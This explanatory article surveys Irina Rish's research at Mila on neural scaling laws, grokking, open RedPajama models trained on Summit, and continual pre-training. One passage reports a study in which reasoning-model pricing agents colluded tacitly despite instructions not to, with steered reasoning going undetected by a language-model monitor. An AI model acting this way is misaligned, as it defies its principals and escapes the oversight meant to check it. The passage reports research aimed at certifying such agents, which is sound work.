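# Irina Rish's research program on scaling laws and open foundation models at Mila

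## Who Irina Rish is and what her program sets out to do

Irina Rish is a computer scientist who studies how neural networks change as they grow and how to keep them learning after their first training ends. She is a full professor at the Université de Montréal and a core faculty member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where she heads the Autonomous AI Lab. Her group fits formulas that predict the performance of large models from that of small ones, trains open models on US government supercomputers, and looks for ways to update those models without retraining them from scratch. She presents this as work towards safe artificial general intelligence (AGI).

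Rish went to school in Samarkand, in Soviet Uzbekistan, studied applied mathematics at the Gubkin Institute in Moscow, and earned a doctorate in AI at the University of California, Irvine, in 1999. She then spent two decades at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State, much of it on problems involving both neuroscience and AI. She moved to Montréal in October 2019. According to Heinrich's 2020 portrait, *AI: a long and winding road*, the idea came from a chance meeting at a conference, where Joëlle Pineau, a Mila researcher who also ran Facebook's AI lab in Montréal, told her that a research chair was open.

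Rish has written more than 200 papers and holds 64 patents, according to the home page of the Canada Excellence Research Chair (CERC) in Autonomous AI Lab. She also advises three companies: 42.com on models for finance, Nolano.ai on forecasting models, and MUUTAA on healthcare supply chains. Older biographies, including the University of Chicago's (2024) and Mila's *Irina Rish*, describe her as Nolano's co-founder and chief science officer. The Mila profile also gives a count of only 120 papers.

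### The chair and its two aims

Two Canadian research chairs support her work. The smaller is an AI chair from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which appointed her in 2019 and renewed the appointment in 2024, according to CIFAR's *Irina Rish*. The larger is the Canada Excellence Research Chair in Autonomous AI, part of a federal scheme for recruiting leading researchers to Canadian universities.

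The government announced the larger chair on 10 September 2020. *Government of Canada recruits world-renowned researcher* (Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, 2020) lists $10 million in federal funding over seven years and nearly $25 million more from Mila, the university and other public and private bodies. Heinrich divides the non-federal money into $4.4 million from the university and $20 million from other sources. An older page of the CERC-AAI Lab dates the federal grant from 2020 to 2027, which fits the Canada Research Chairs rule that such an award runs for seven years once the holder starts.

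In the slide deck *Lag-LLama*, named after one of the lab's models, Rish states the chair's objective as moving from narrow to general AI and from human-dependent to autonomous AI. A narrow system does one job and fails at others, while a human-dependent one needs engineers to step in whenever its circumstances change. Rish described the second aim more fully in an interview with Davidson (2021), *Irina Rish wants to solve one of AI's biggest challenges*. She wanted algorithms that "can learn on their own by reusing past knowledge", and that also detect when old and new data have nothing in common and expand the model if necessary.

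These aims have not changed since 2020, but Rish's approach has. In the government's announcement, which was mainly about neuroscience, Rish and her team were to bridge the gaps between AI, biology, neuroscience and psychology. The CERC-AAI Lab's newer page lists five lines of research. The first two are building large models on supercomputers and predicting how they scale, and the last is biologically inspired models of behaviour. Her slides help to explain the change. In them, she lists several research fields that all try to make AI cope with new situations, then asks whether scale alone might be one path to solving them all. She also quotes *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. On that view, copying the brain's design by hand is unlikely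 to be the best approach. Rish has kept the neuroscience but now applies ideas about scaling to it, asking what "scaling laws" evolution followed from single cells to brains.

Rish uses two definitions of AGI. The slides use OpenAI's, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Towards AGI* (Rish, 2025), the description of her autumn 2025 course, describes it as a broad, versatile form of AI that adapts rapidly to new tasks while keeping what it learned before. The first definition concerns economic results and the second concerns how a system learns, so a system could conceivably meet the first without meeting the second, for instance if its makers retrained it every few months.

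### The basic concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors on examples. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that made this approach famous, has about 175 billion parameters.

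This long, expensive first stage is called pre-training. It doesn't require a specific application in advance. With further training, or just a few examples in its input, the resulting model can translate, summarise or answer questions. Researchers call such a model a foundation model. Adapting one model to many uses saves effort, but *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the Stanford report that introduced the term, warned that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects.

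Generalization is a model's ability to do well on data it did not see in training. This is easier when the new data resemble the training data. Rish has worked for years on the harder case, "out-of-distribution" generalization, where the new data differ in kind. Davidson gives the example of self-driving vehicles that work well in controlled settings and struggle in unfamiliar ones. The same problem arises in Rish's medical research, since a pattern that marks a mental disorder in one hospital's brain scans is of little use if it does not appear in another's.

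In continual learning, data arrive in sequence, and the model has to learn from each new batch without losing what it knew. Neural networks are bad at this by default because training on new data overwrites the parameters that encoded the old, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Protecting those parameters too strictly preserves what the model knew but leaves it hardly able to adapt, while letting them change freely allows it to adapt quickly but makes it forget just as fast. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

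Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values. It is separate from capability, so a more capable model can be better or worse aligned. The lab says it plans to study how measures of both capability and alignment change with scale.

### A formula for growth

The simplest neural scaling law is a power law with a constant added:

y = a + b·x^(−c)

Here y is a measure of error, and x is the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the computing power used for training. The constant a is the error that remains however large x becomes, b sets the height of the curve, and c sets how fast the error falls towards a. Plotting y − a against x on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −c, which is why a few measurements on small models can suggest how a large one will perform.

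In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured error by the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. For models with ample data and training, they found that the loss is close to (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters. This is the formula above with a set to zero and c to 0.076. It gives a loss of about 2.38 for one billion parameters, 1.99 for ten billion and 1.67 for a hundred billion, which means the typical probability of the correct next token rises from about 9 percent to 14 and then 19. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.84, and each doubling by 0.95.

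The exponent of 0.076 is small, so halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so the figures for ten and a hundred billion are extrapolations. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, although they saw no sign of this in their data. A formula that lets the loss fall toward zero will therefore become inaccurate at some scale, and data from small models may not reveal where.

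The idea is older than large language models. In *Learning Curves*, an AT&T Bell Laboratories paper usually dated 1994, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the errors of classifiers as their training data grew. Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude of data. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended it to model size in 2019, and Kaplan and colleagues extended it to computing power in 2020 and brought it to wide attention.

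Rish's group took up scaling laws because many measures of performance do not follow a single power law. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), which Rish co-wrote, treats the single power law as a special case of a more flexible curve.

### How the parts fit together

In *Scaling Laws and Emergent Behaviors in Foundation Models*, Rish gives two reasons to forecast how models will change as they grow. One is to choose learning methods that will still work well when more computing power is available. The other is safety, because some abilities and tendencies appear abruptly as models grow, and developers want to know about them beforehand.

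The first reason also motivated the earlier work at Bell Laboratories. Cortes and colleagues pointed out that the classifier with the lowest error on 10,000 training examples may fall behind a rival once there are more than 15,000. They used their method to decide whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training on the full set of 60,000 examples. From three measurements on smaller sets, they predicted that its error on the full set would be less than half that of the older network. When they trained it on the full set, the result agreed well with the prediction. Rish calls scaling laws "investment tools" in the same spirit. Her slides give a later case from image recognition, where transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) do worse than the older convolutional networks when data are scarce but better when data are plentiful.

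Bell's prediction, though, extended only a few times beyond the range of its data. Developers of foundation models may want to predict much further ahead, and testing those forecasts requires training large models. That is difficult for a university. In *Scaling Laws, Emergent Behaviors, and AI Democratization*, Rish observes that companies own most of the computing power and that the gap is widening. So she applies for time on public machines, chiefly through INCITE, a US Department of Energy program, and aims to release the resulting models openly. Her motives are political as well as scientific, since she wants to keep the most advanced AI from being concentrated in a few large companies.

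A model built this way starts to go out of date as soon as its training data end. The standard remedy is to combine the old and new data and train again from scratch, which discards the computing time and human effort that went into the earlier model. A company may have the resources to do that, but a laboratory with a fixed allocation of supercomputer hours has more reason to look for a method that needs less computing. The third part of the program is therefore continual pre-training, in which the existing model is trained further on new data. The forecasts are relevant here too, because Rish asks of every continual-learning method whether it will still help at large scale or become another example of Sutton's lesson.

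Continual pre-training fits the chair's second aim less closely. Engineers still collect the new data, choose the training settings and decide when to begin. The method makes a model cheaper to maintain, but it falls well short of the system Rish described in 2021, which would detect by itself that the world had changed.

### What the lab works on in 2026

The lab's home page names four recent topics: forecasting that combines numerical data with written context, adaptation to changing data without forgetting, defences against malicious instructions that AI agents come across, and collusion between autonomous agents that make market decisions. The first two continue the older program. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, May 2026) also continues it, extending the forecasting formula to cases where several quantities, such as model size and data, vary at once. Rish's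 neuroscience work continues too. Her Mila profile lists a recent paper on MEEGNet, a software library for analysing magnetic recordings of brain activity, which its developers tested on data from 643 people.

The work on agents is a newer direction. One example is *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which studies agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers had the agents set prices in a Bertrand market, a textbook model in which rival sellers of the same product undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. The agents tended towards tacit collusion, keeping prices up without any agreement, even when they were told not to collude. The researchers could also push the agents' reasoning towards extreme collusion or strong competition in ways that a second language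 model failed to detect when it read the written reasoning.

This matters in law because distinguishing collusion from competition often depends on evidence of intent, and here neither the firm's instructions nor the agent's reasoning provides any. The paper therefore argues that such agents should have to pass tests of their behaviour before they make decisions in real markets. The case for these tests is strong, since the two obvious alternatives failed in the experiments. It is less clear how widely the tendency extends, because the experiments covered only one model in one stylised market. There is also some evidence that agents can be steered towards competitive prices, which the paper describes as preliminary.

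## Predicting how models change as they grow

In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, Rish (2023) divides her group's forecasting work into two kinds. Open-box prediction uses measurements from inside the training process, such as fluctuations in the loss. Closed-box prediction uses only a system's performance, so it can be used on a system that belongs to someone else. Scaling laws are closed-box tools, but fitting them requires performance figures at several scales, which an outsider may not have.

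### Early signs of grokking

Her example of open-box prediction concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, keeps failing on new ones for thousands of steps, and then abruptly gets almost all of them right. This happens only with certain training settings. Finding them takes many long runs, because a run that seems to have failed may just need more time.

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou, Rish and colleagues looked for an early sign of grokking. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on modular addition, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 96 and giving the remainder after division by 97. In one run, with half of all possible sums as training data, the network memorised those sums in under 300 steps but took about 7,000 to master the rest.

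Training loss oscillated early on in networks that later grokked. The researchers measured these oscillations by filtering out the slow trend in the loss over the first 400 steps and calculating the variance of what remained. They repeated this for a grid of learning rates (the size of each update) and weight decays (a penalty that keeps parameters small). Across the grid, the variance showed a similar pattern to accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. If this sign is reliable, a researcher could use it to identify runs that won't grok and stop them after 4 percent of their planned length.

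A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that the network may be moving along a valley in the loss with steep sides and an almost flat floor. Each update would then bounce the network between the walls while it advanced slowly along the floor. Curvature measurements fit this explanation, since the loss curved strongly in its steepest direction and hardly at all in its flattest.

The evidence is still thin. The resemblance between the two maps does not measure how often individual forecasts are correct, and the network and its tasks were small and artificial. High learning rates also increased the oscillations without producing grokking. For simplicity, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues counted every run that generalised as grokking, including runs with no long delay, so the oscillations may indicate whether a network will generalise at all, but they do not predict when.

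Later open-box work has focused on when grokking will occur. Loss and accuracy do not directly reveal this, so *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tracks the distribution of other quantities during training. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), two geometric measures peaked before grokking on both datasets. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports a signal, based on the pattern of recent parameter updates, that appeared in all 12 runs that grokked and in only 1 of 24 that did not. However, that comparison is between values from early training and values from after grokking, so it shows that the signal accompanies grokking but does not establish that it appears beforehand.

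### What a single power law cannot express

The simple scaling law from the previous section, y = a + b·x^(−c), has a slope of −bc·x^(−c−1). When b and c are positive, the slope is negative at every scale, so the error always falls as x grows. The slope's rate of change, bc(c+1)·x^(−c−2), is always positive, so the curve also keeps getting flatter.

Real networks break both rules. In double descent, the error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as the model or dataset grows, so the slope changes sign. Other curves have an inflection point, so they get steeper before they get flatter. The error stays near the level of random guessing, drops steeply and then levels off. A flat stretch may therefore mean that a model has finished improving or that it has not yet begun, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*.

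Even ordinary language-model losses can curve too much for a single power law to fit. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that a single power law did not capture the curvature in its data at both small and large scales and extrapolated poorly. The paper therefore adds a second power-law term.

### The broken neural scaling law

Caballero and colleagues took their more general remedy from astrophysics, where researchers commonly use "smoothly broken" power laws. The broken neural scaling law (BNSL) is:

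y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

The symbol ∏ means that the formula multiplies together one factor for each break, from i = 1 to n. As before, y measures performance and x is the quantity that grows, which can now also be the number of training steps. If a is zero, the curve on logarithmic axes looks like n + 1 nearly straight segments with bends between them. The constants have these meanings:

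- n is the number of breaks. With n = 0 the formula becomes the simple power law.
- a and b are, as in the simple power law, the limit that y approaches and the height of the curve.
- c0 is the steepness of the first segment.
- c_i is the change in steepness at break i.
- d_i is the scale at which break i occurs.
- f_i sets how gradual the break is. A small value gives a sharp bend and a large one a wide curve.

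Far below a break, x/d_i is small, so the factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. Far above the break, the factor is close to (x/d_i)^(−c_i), which adds c_i to the steepness of the curve's fall. A negative c_i can therefore make the curve rise. For example, with c0 = 0.3, c1 = −0.5 and c2 = 0.6, y falls as x^(−0.3), rises as x^0.2 and then falls as x^(−0.4), a pattern called double descent.

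The constant f_i matters most for forecasting. In a curve with one break, where a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0, c1 = 0.5 and d1 = 1,000, the error starts at 1, the level of random guessing, and eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of x.

| x | y with a sharp break (f1 = 0.1) | y with a smooth break (f1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.816 |
| 1,000 | 0.966 | 0.707 |
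| 10,000 | 0.316 | 0.302 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Both curves end in the same place. The smooth curve has already dropped by about 5 percent at x = 100 and 18 percent at x = 500, so someone measuring small models would see the improvement coming. The sharp curve has dropped by only about 0.005 percent at x = 500, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs, so they would not see the improvement coming.

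### How far the forecasts reach

A good fit to existing data is weak evidence for BNSL, because each break adds three constants and, with enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted it to data from smaller scales and checked its predictions at larger ones.

The main test used an existing benchmark of scaling curves to compare BNSL with four earlier formulas. In the 72 vision tasks, image classifiers pre-trained on increasing amounts of data learn new categories from a few examples. BNSL gave the best extrapolation on 69.44 percent of these tasks, and the next best formula on 13.89 percent. On the 20 language tasks, BNSL was best on 75 percent, and the next best formulas on 10 percent each.

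The gain varied a lot. For one large classifier on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, BNSL's typical error was about 0.7 percent, compared with about 13 percent for the simple power law with a constant. On several curves for another image collection, Caltech101, BNSL did clearly worse than the simple law.

In one case, Caballero and colleagues used the formula to extrapolate accurately to scales more than 100,000 times larger than those in the fitting data. Noise is a bigger obstacle than distance. They used GPT-3's published scores at seven sizes to predict its scores at the eighth, and succeeded for some tasks. For many others, they judged that results vary so much between training runs that a forecast would need considerably more than seven data points.

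The most serious obstacle is a sharp break. Caballero and colleagues studied one by training a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The break lies near 415 training examples, but BNSL predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fitting data extended to at least 720. In a noise-free simulation, equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs, they still needed data up to 415 examples. Reducing noise can therefore lower the dataset size needed for an accurate prediction to about the break, but hardly below it.

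BNSL can offer only limited help with safety. Caballero and colleagues count any curve with at least one break as emergent, and under that broad definition BNSL often predicts emergent behaviour. But developers worry about the abrupt cases, which have a large c_i and a small f_i. Caballero and colleagues state that no current method can extrapolate past such a break if it lies far beyond the largest model anyone has measured.

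### Several quantities at once

BNSL models the effect of one quantity at a time, but a developer has to choose model size, data and training time together, and the effect of each depends on the others. In May 2026, Caballero and colleagues published the unified neural scaling law (UNSL), which is designed to model these quantities together.

The core of the formula multiplies powers of the inputs, so where a break falls in one input depends on the others. With model size N and dataset size D, a break occurs wherever N^p·D^q equals some constant. If p and q are both 1 and the constant is one million, the break comes at 1,000 examples for a model of size 1,000 and at 100 examples for a model of size 10,000.

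UNSL adds separate terms for bottlenecks. An older two-input formula, y = a + b1·N^(−c1) + b2·D^(−c2), shows the idea. However large N becomes, the error cannot fall below a + b2·D^(−c2), because data is still limited. UNSL also allows breaks within these terms.

Other terms cover overfitting, where a network trains repeatedly on the same data and gets worse on new data, and hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. A higher learning rate, for example, helps up to a point and then does harm. UNSL represents such reversals by adding a falling power law to a rising one, as in b·x^(−c) + g·x^h, where the first term dominates at small x and the second at large x. It also caps the error with expressions of the form 1/(1/R + 1/m), which stay close to R when R is small and approach m as R grows. This keeps the predicted error from exceeding a limit m, such as the error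 from random guessing.

Caballero and colleagues report that UNSL gave the best extrapolation on 60.87 percent of 23 vision tasks and 88.89 percent of 9 language tasks. Its strongest rivals were versions the team had made by removing parts of UNSL. All of these can in principle express the same curves, so the comparison is good evidence that the added structure helps, but weaker evidence that UNSL beats the best alternative another group could design.

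Neither of the two formulas from earlier work had the lowest error on any task. One of them, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training on repeated data, had about eight times UNSL's error on a set of language-model results. This is the more impressive comparison because those results came from Muennighoff's own work.

Caballero and colleagues tested UNSL on sparse parity, a puzzle in which the answer depends on 4 of 40 input bits and a network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. UNSL extrapolated the curve accurately, but a noiseless simulation again showed that the fitting data must lie close to each break. Having several inputs may give researchers more ways to collect data near a break. In the example with N and D, a small model with plenty of data reaches the same break as a large model with little data.

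### Tests by other groups

Predictors that learn from past training runs are the most direct challenge to formulas of this kind. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 144 public runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For each new run, the network takes the model's accuracy over the first 20 percent of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts accuracy over the rest. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

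It also beat BNSL on average, although BNSL did slightly better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. BNSL's error on two unfamiliar model families, Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, was about four times its error on runs that differed from the training data only in their random starting point.

Caballero and colleagues originally used BNSL, in 2022, to predict the later part of a curve from the early part of the same curve. Hu and colleagues instead fitted one BNSL per task to the relation between loss and accuracy in other models, then applied it to the new model. They gave BNSL the new model's true future loss, which was an advantage, but none of its accuracy scores. The fourfold rise therefore shows that the relation between loss and accuracy does not carry over well from one model family to another. It does not show how well BNSL would have extended Pythia's own curve.

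In an experiment in the same paper, a version of the learned predictor given only past accuracy achieved roughly 90 percent of the improvement over the S-shaped curve, which suggests that the missing scores mattered a lot. But past accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because an older learned predictor that was also given it did only about as well as the S-shaped curve.

Lee and colleagues ran a test much closer to BNSL's original purpose, fitting each formula to the early part of a curve and scoring it on the rest. They also trained a predictor on 1.6 million artificial curves, some with breaks and some with double descent. The table gives the average error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.04 means roughly 4 percent.

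| Curves | BNSL | Best of four other formulas | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 from image classification | 0.0406 | 0.0415 | 0.0280 |
| 44 from language tasks | 0.0223 | 0.0249 | 0.0194 |
| 16 with double descent | 0.0468 | 0.0910 | 0.0335 |
| 192 from a large language-model collection | 0.0998 | 0.0410 | 0.0271 |

BNSL clearly outperforms the other formulas only on double descent, a pattern they cannot express. On image classification, where it did best on most of the individual tasks in 2022, its average is just 2 percent better than the runner-up's, because a few large errors offset many small advantages. On the large collection of language models, it ranks last of the five formulas.

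BNSL does poorly on double-descent curves when the last known points are rising, because it predicts that the error will rise forever. The learned predictor was trained on enough such curves to predict a fall. But learning does not remove the difficulty of predicting what follows an unseen break. Lee and colleagues deliberately left out training examples in which a falling curve meets such a break, because almost anything could follow, and their predictor missed a rise after one.

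Simpler formulas can also predict as well as a BNSL. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared a BNSL with one break to a power law for the logarithm of accuracy, −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy and C is computing power. The power law has only two constants, compared with the BNSL's six, but still gives an S-shaped curve for Q. When predicting results for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fitting data, each formula was more accurate on 6 of 12 benchmarks. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for the power law and 2.5 for the BNSL.

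The only outside test of UNSL covered here comes from robotics. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions. They fitted four formulas to models with up to 2 billion parameters and tested them on models with 4 and 8 billion. A power law whose exponent changes steadily with computing power did best on both real and simulated scenes, and BNSL came second. UNSL beat the plain power law on real scenes but did worse on simulated ones, with an error of 0.0057 against 0.0037. The test could not show UNSL's main advantage because the curves related error to computing power alone.

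An accurate error curve may not be enough to predict a new ability. The robot models' prediction error fell smoothly as computing power increased, but in simulation none of them could push an object towards a target until training had used about 10^22 arithmetic operations. To forecast that ability from the curve, a developer would also have to know how low the error must be before a robot can push things.

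## Training open models on public supercomputers and keeping them up to date

Rish's group trains its large models with computing time from the US Department of Energy. The lab announced in *Our international collaboration won the DOE INCITE award* (November 2022) that it would have time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

### The INCITE award

INCITE awarded the project 990,000 node-hours for 2023 (INCITE, 2024). A node-hour is one hour's use of one of Summit's 4,608 nodes. Each node has six V100s, Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) introduced in 2017, so the award comes to 5.94 million GPU-hours. That is about 680 GPUs running continuously for a year, or all of Summit for about nine days. Rish was the only one of that year's 56 winners based in Canada, according to India Education Diary's *Université de Montréal's Professor bags a big U.S. prize honour*.

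Her co-investigators were Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a grassroots research collective, and Jenia Jitsev of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, who also founded LAION, a non-profit for open AI. IBM Research and the Tokyo Institute of Technology took part in the original June 2022 proposal. The start-up Ontocord.ai and groups at ETH Zurich and Stanford joined in 2023.

According to the lab's summary of the project, *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*, the team would train large models on text and images and study how they scale. It would then extend them to other kinds of data, enable them to learn continually, and apply them to healthcare and brain imaging. The team also promised to release the models publicly. Rish said the award would help show that "universities and open source communities can compete in this field".

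How far they could compete depended on how much training the award allowed. A V100 can perform at most about 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training reached 30 percent of that speed, which is generous for Summit, the award would supply about 8 × 10^23 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, needed about 3 × 10^23. In principle, the award was enough to train two such models.

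Companies were already using far more computation than the award provided. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, which is nearly 50 times the whole award. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, or more than 600 times the award. Rish's collaboration therefore could not match the largest models, but it could still train good small ones and run controlled experiments that need several models of the same size.

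### RedPajama-INCITE

The collaboration's best-known models grew out of an attempt to copy LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in February 2023. Researchers could obtain LLaMA's parameters but not its training data. The RedPajama project aimed to rebuild the data from public sources, train models on it, and release everything.

The company Together, which provides computing services for AI, worked on the project with Ontocord.ai, ETH Zurich, Stanford, EleutherAI, LAION and Rish's lab. The last three contributed the time on Summit. Quentin Anthony, who worked with EleutherAI and Rish's group, adapted the training software to Summit.

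*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset, which contains about 1.2 trillion tokens. Almost three-quarters come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from sources such as computer code, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Meta had not said which Common Crawl snapshots it used for the original dataset or exactly how it filtered them, so the team chose five snapshots and set its quality filter to keep roughly as much text as Meta had reported. The copy therefore resembles the original in size and composition but probably differs in content.

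Summit's main processors used a different instruction set from most modern computers, so the team had to build PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, from source code. Slow links between nodes limited how many nodes the team could use at once. The team trained the larger model on 3,072 GPUs and the smaller one on 1,536.

The V100 also does not support bf16, a 16-bit number format whose wide range of values helps keep training stable. The team had to use an older format, fp16, in which very small numbers become zero. To avoid losing small updates this way, the team multiplied the loss by a large factor during the calculation, a technique called loss scaling. It also used a lower learning rate than Meta had, which may have left the models less well trained.

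The CERC-AAI Lab's *Projects* page lists one trillion training tokens for each model, but Weber and colleagues give that figure only for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training of the 3-billion-parameter model stopped at 800 billion tokens, when, according to Together's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023), the model had "stabilized".

The smaller model did well for its size, scoring 0.406 on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that averages results from 16 kinds of task. Pythia-2.8B, an earlier open model, scored 0.377. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.431, behind LLaMA at 0.472 and two other open models, Falcon and MPT, at about 0.44. Weber and colleagues attribute the gap partly to fp16 and partly to differences between the two datasets, but they did not train a model that would separate these causes.

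A version of the larger model with extra training on worked examples of many tasks scored 0.492. In June 2023, Together's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023) presented it as the best open model of its size on HELM. The comparison was uneven, because the LLaMA model had received no such extra training. The ranking also depended on the benchmark. On eight other tests, it averaged 68.6 percent, compared with 71.6 for Falcon and 72.0 for a version of MPT with similar extra training.

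These scores are now only of historical interest. Much stronger open-weight models are available, as Rish hoped, but the leading ones come from companies rather than universities.

RedPajama's more lasting contribution may be its data. Many open-weight models are released without their training data, so outsiders can use them but cannot check what they were trained on. Weber and colleagues list several later models that used the RedPajama datasets, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Snowflake's Arctic. Open data also make it easier to update a model, because the method Rish's group developed for this needs some of the old training data.

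### Why updating a model is difficult

If a laboratory trains a model on 300 billion tokens and then collects 300 billion more, simply resuming training on the new data often works badly. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) studied why this happens and how to fix it in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*.

Part of the problem is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of training so that the model learns fast, then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak, so that the model can settle. Training therefore ends at a low learning rate. If it resumes at that rate, the parameters move only a little with each batch, and the model may see all the new data without learning much from it.

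The remedy is to raise the learning rate again and then lower it. In the experiments, the rate returned to its original peak over the first 1 percent of the new training, then fell to a tenth of that peak by the end. Models trained this way learned the new data better than models trained at a constant rate, whether high or low.

Larger steps also cause more forgetting, because when every batch contains only new data, the loss does not penalise mistakes on the old data. When Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate and kept training on the original dataset, the loss on that dataset temporarily rose by up to 0.1. When they switched to a new dataset, it rose by 0.35, so most of the damage came from the change of data and the rest from the higher learning rate.

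Replay limits forgetting by putting some old data into every batch. An update that makes the model worse on the old data then increases the loss, so training counteracts it. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so each old token replaced a new one. With 5 percent replay, a run of 300 billion tokens contained 285 billion new tokens and 15 billion old ones.

### How well the method works

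The experiments started with models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English dataset from 2020. To test a mild change in data, the researchers continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama that is also mainly English. To test a stronger one, they used about 200 billion tokens of German web text. They compared each updated model with one trained from scratch on both datasets combined. The table gives the final losses (lower is better).

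| Model and new data | Training | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million parameters, English | Update, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Update, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Full retraining | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million parameters, German | Update, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Update, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Full retraining | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
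| 9.6 billion parameters, English | Update, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Update, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Full retraining | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

The German case shows how severe forgetting can be. The small model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the update. Without replay, it rose to 3.56, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell to a quarter of its earlier value. With 25 percent replay, that probability fell by only about 15 percent. Even 1 percent replay limited the loss to 2.83.

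Replay did little harm to performance on the new data. In all three cases the updated model did slightly better than the retrained one on the new dataset and slightly worse on the old one, so the two were close or equal on average. A laboratory that cares mainly about preserving old abilities would still have reason to retrain, or to replay more.

If the first model already exists, updating it takes much less training than starting over. The English update took 300 billion tokens, while full retraining took 600 billion. The difference would grow with every further update. Over four updates to the first model, each adding 300 billion tokens, retraining every time would take 4.2 trillion tokens in total, while continual pre-training would take 1.2 trillion. But Ibrahim and colleagues mostly tested a single update, so they did not show that quality holds up over several.

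The larger model's benchmark results were similar overall, averaging 47.7 percent after the update with replay and 48.0 percent after full retraining. The one exception was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The updated model scored 28.8 percent on it, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the retrained model scored 37.8 percent. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that limited training data caused the low score. They note that another group later used the same techniques and saw MMLU scores improve. This makes a general flaw in the method less likely, but it does not explain the gap in their own experiment.

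Ibrahim and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and tested only two model sizes. When they fed SlimPajama to a model one subject area at a time, the results were poor, so they recommend mixing subjects in each update. Replay also requires the model's original training data, which someone who downloads an open-weight model often cannot get. They suggest that text generated by the model might serve as a substitute, but they left this for future work.

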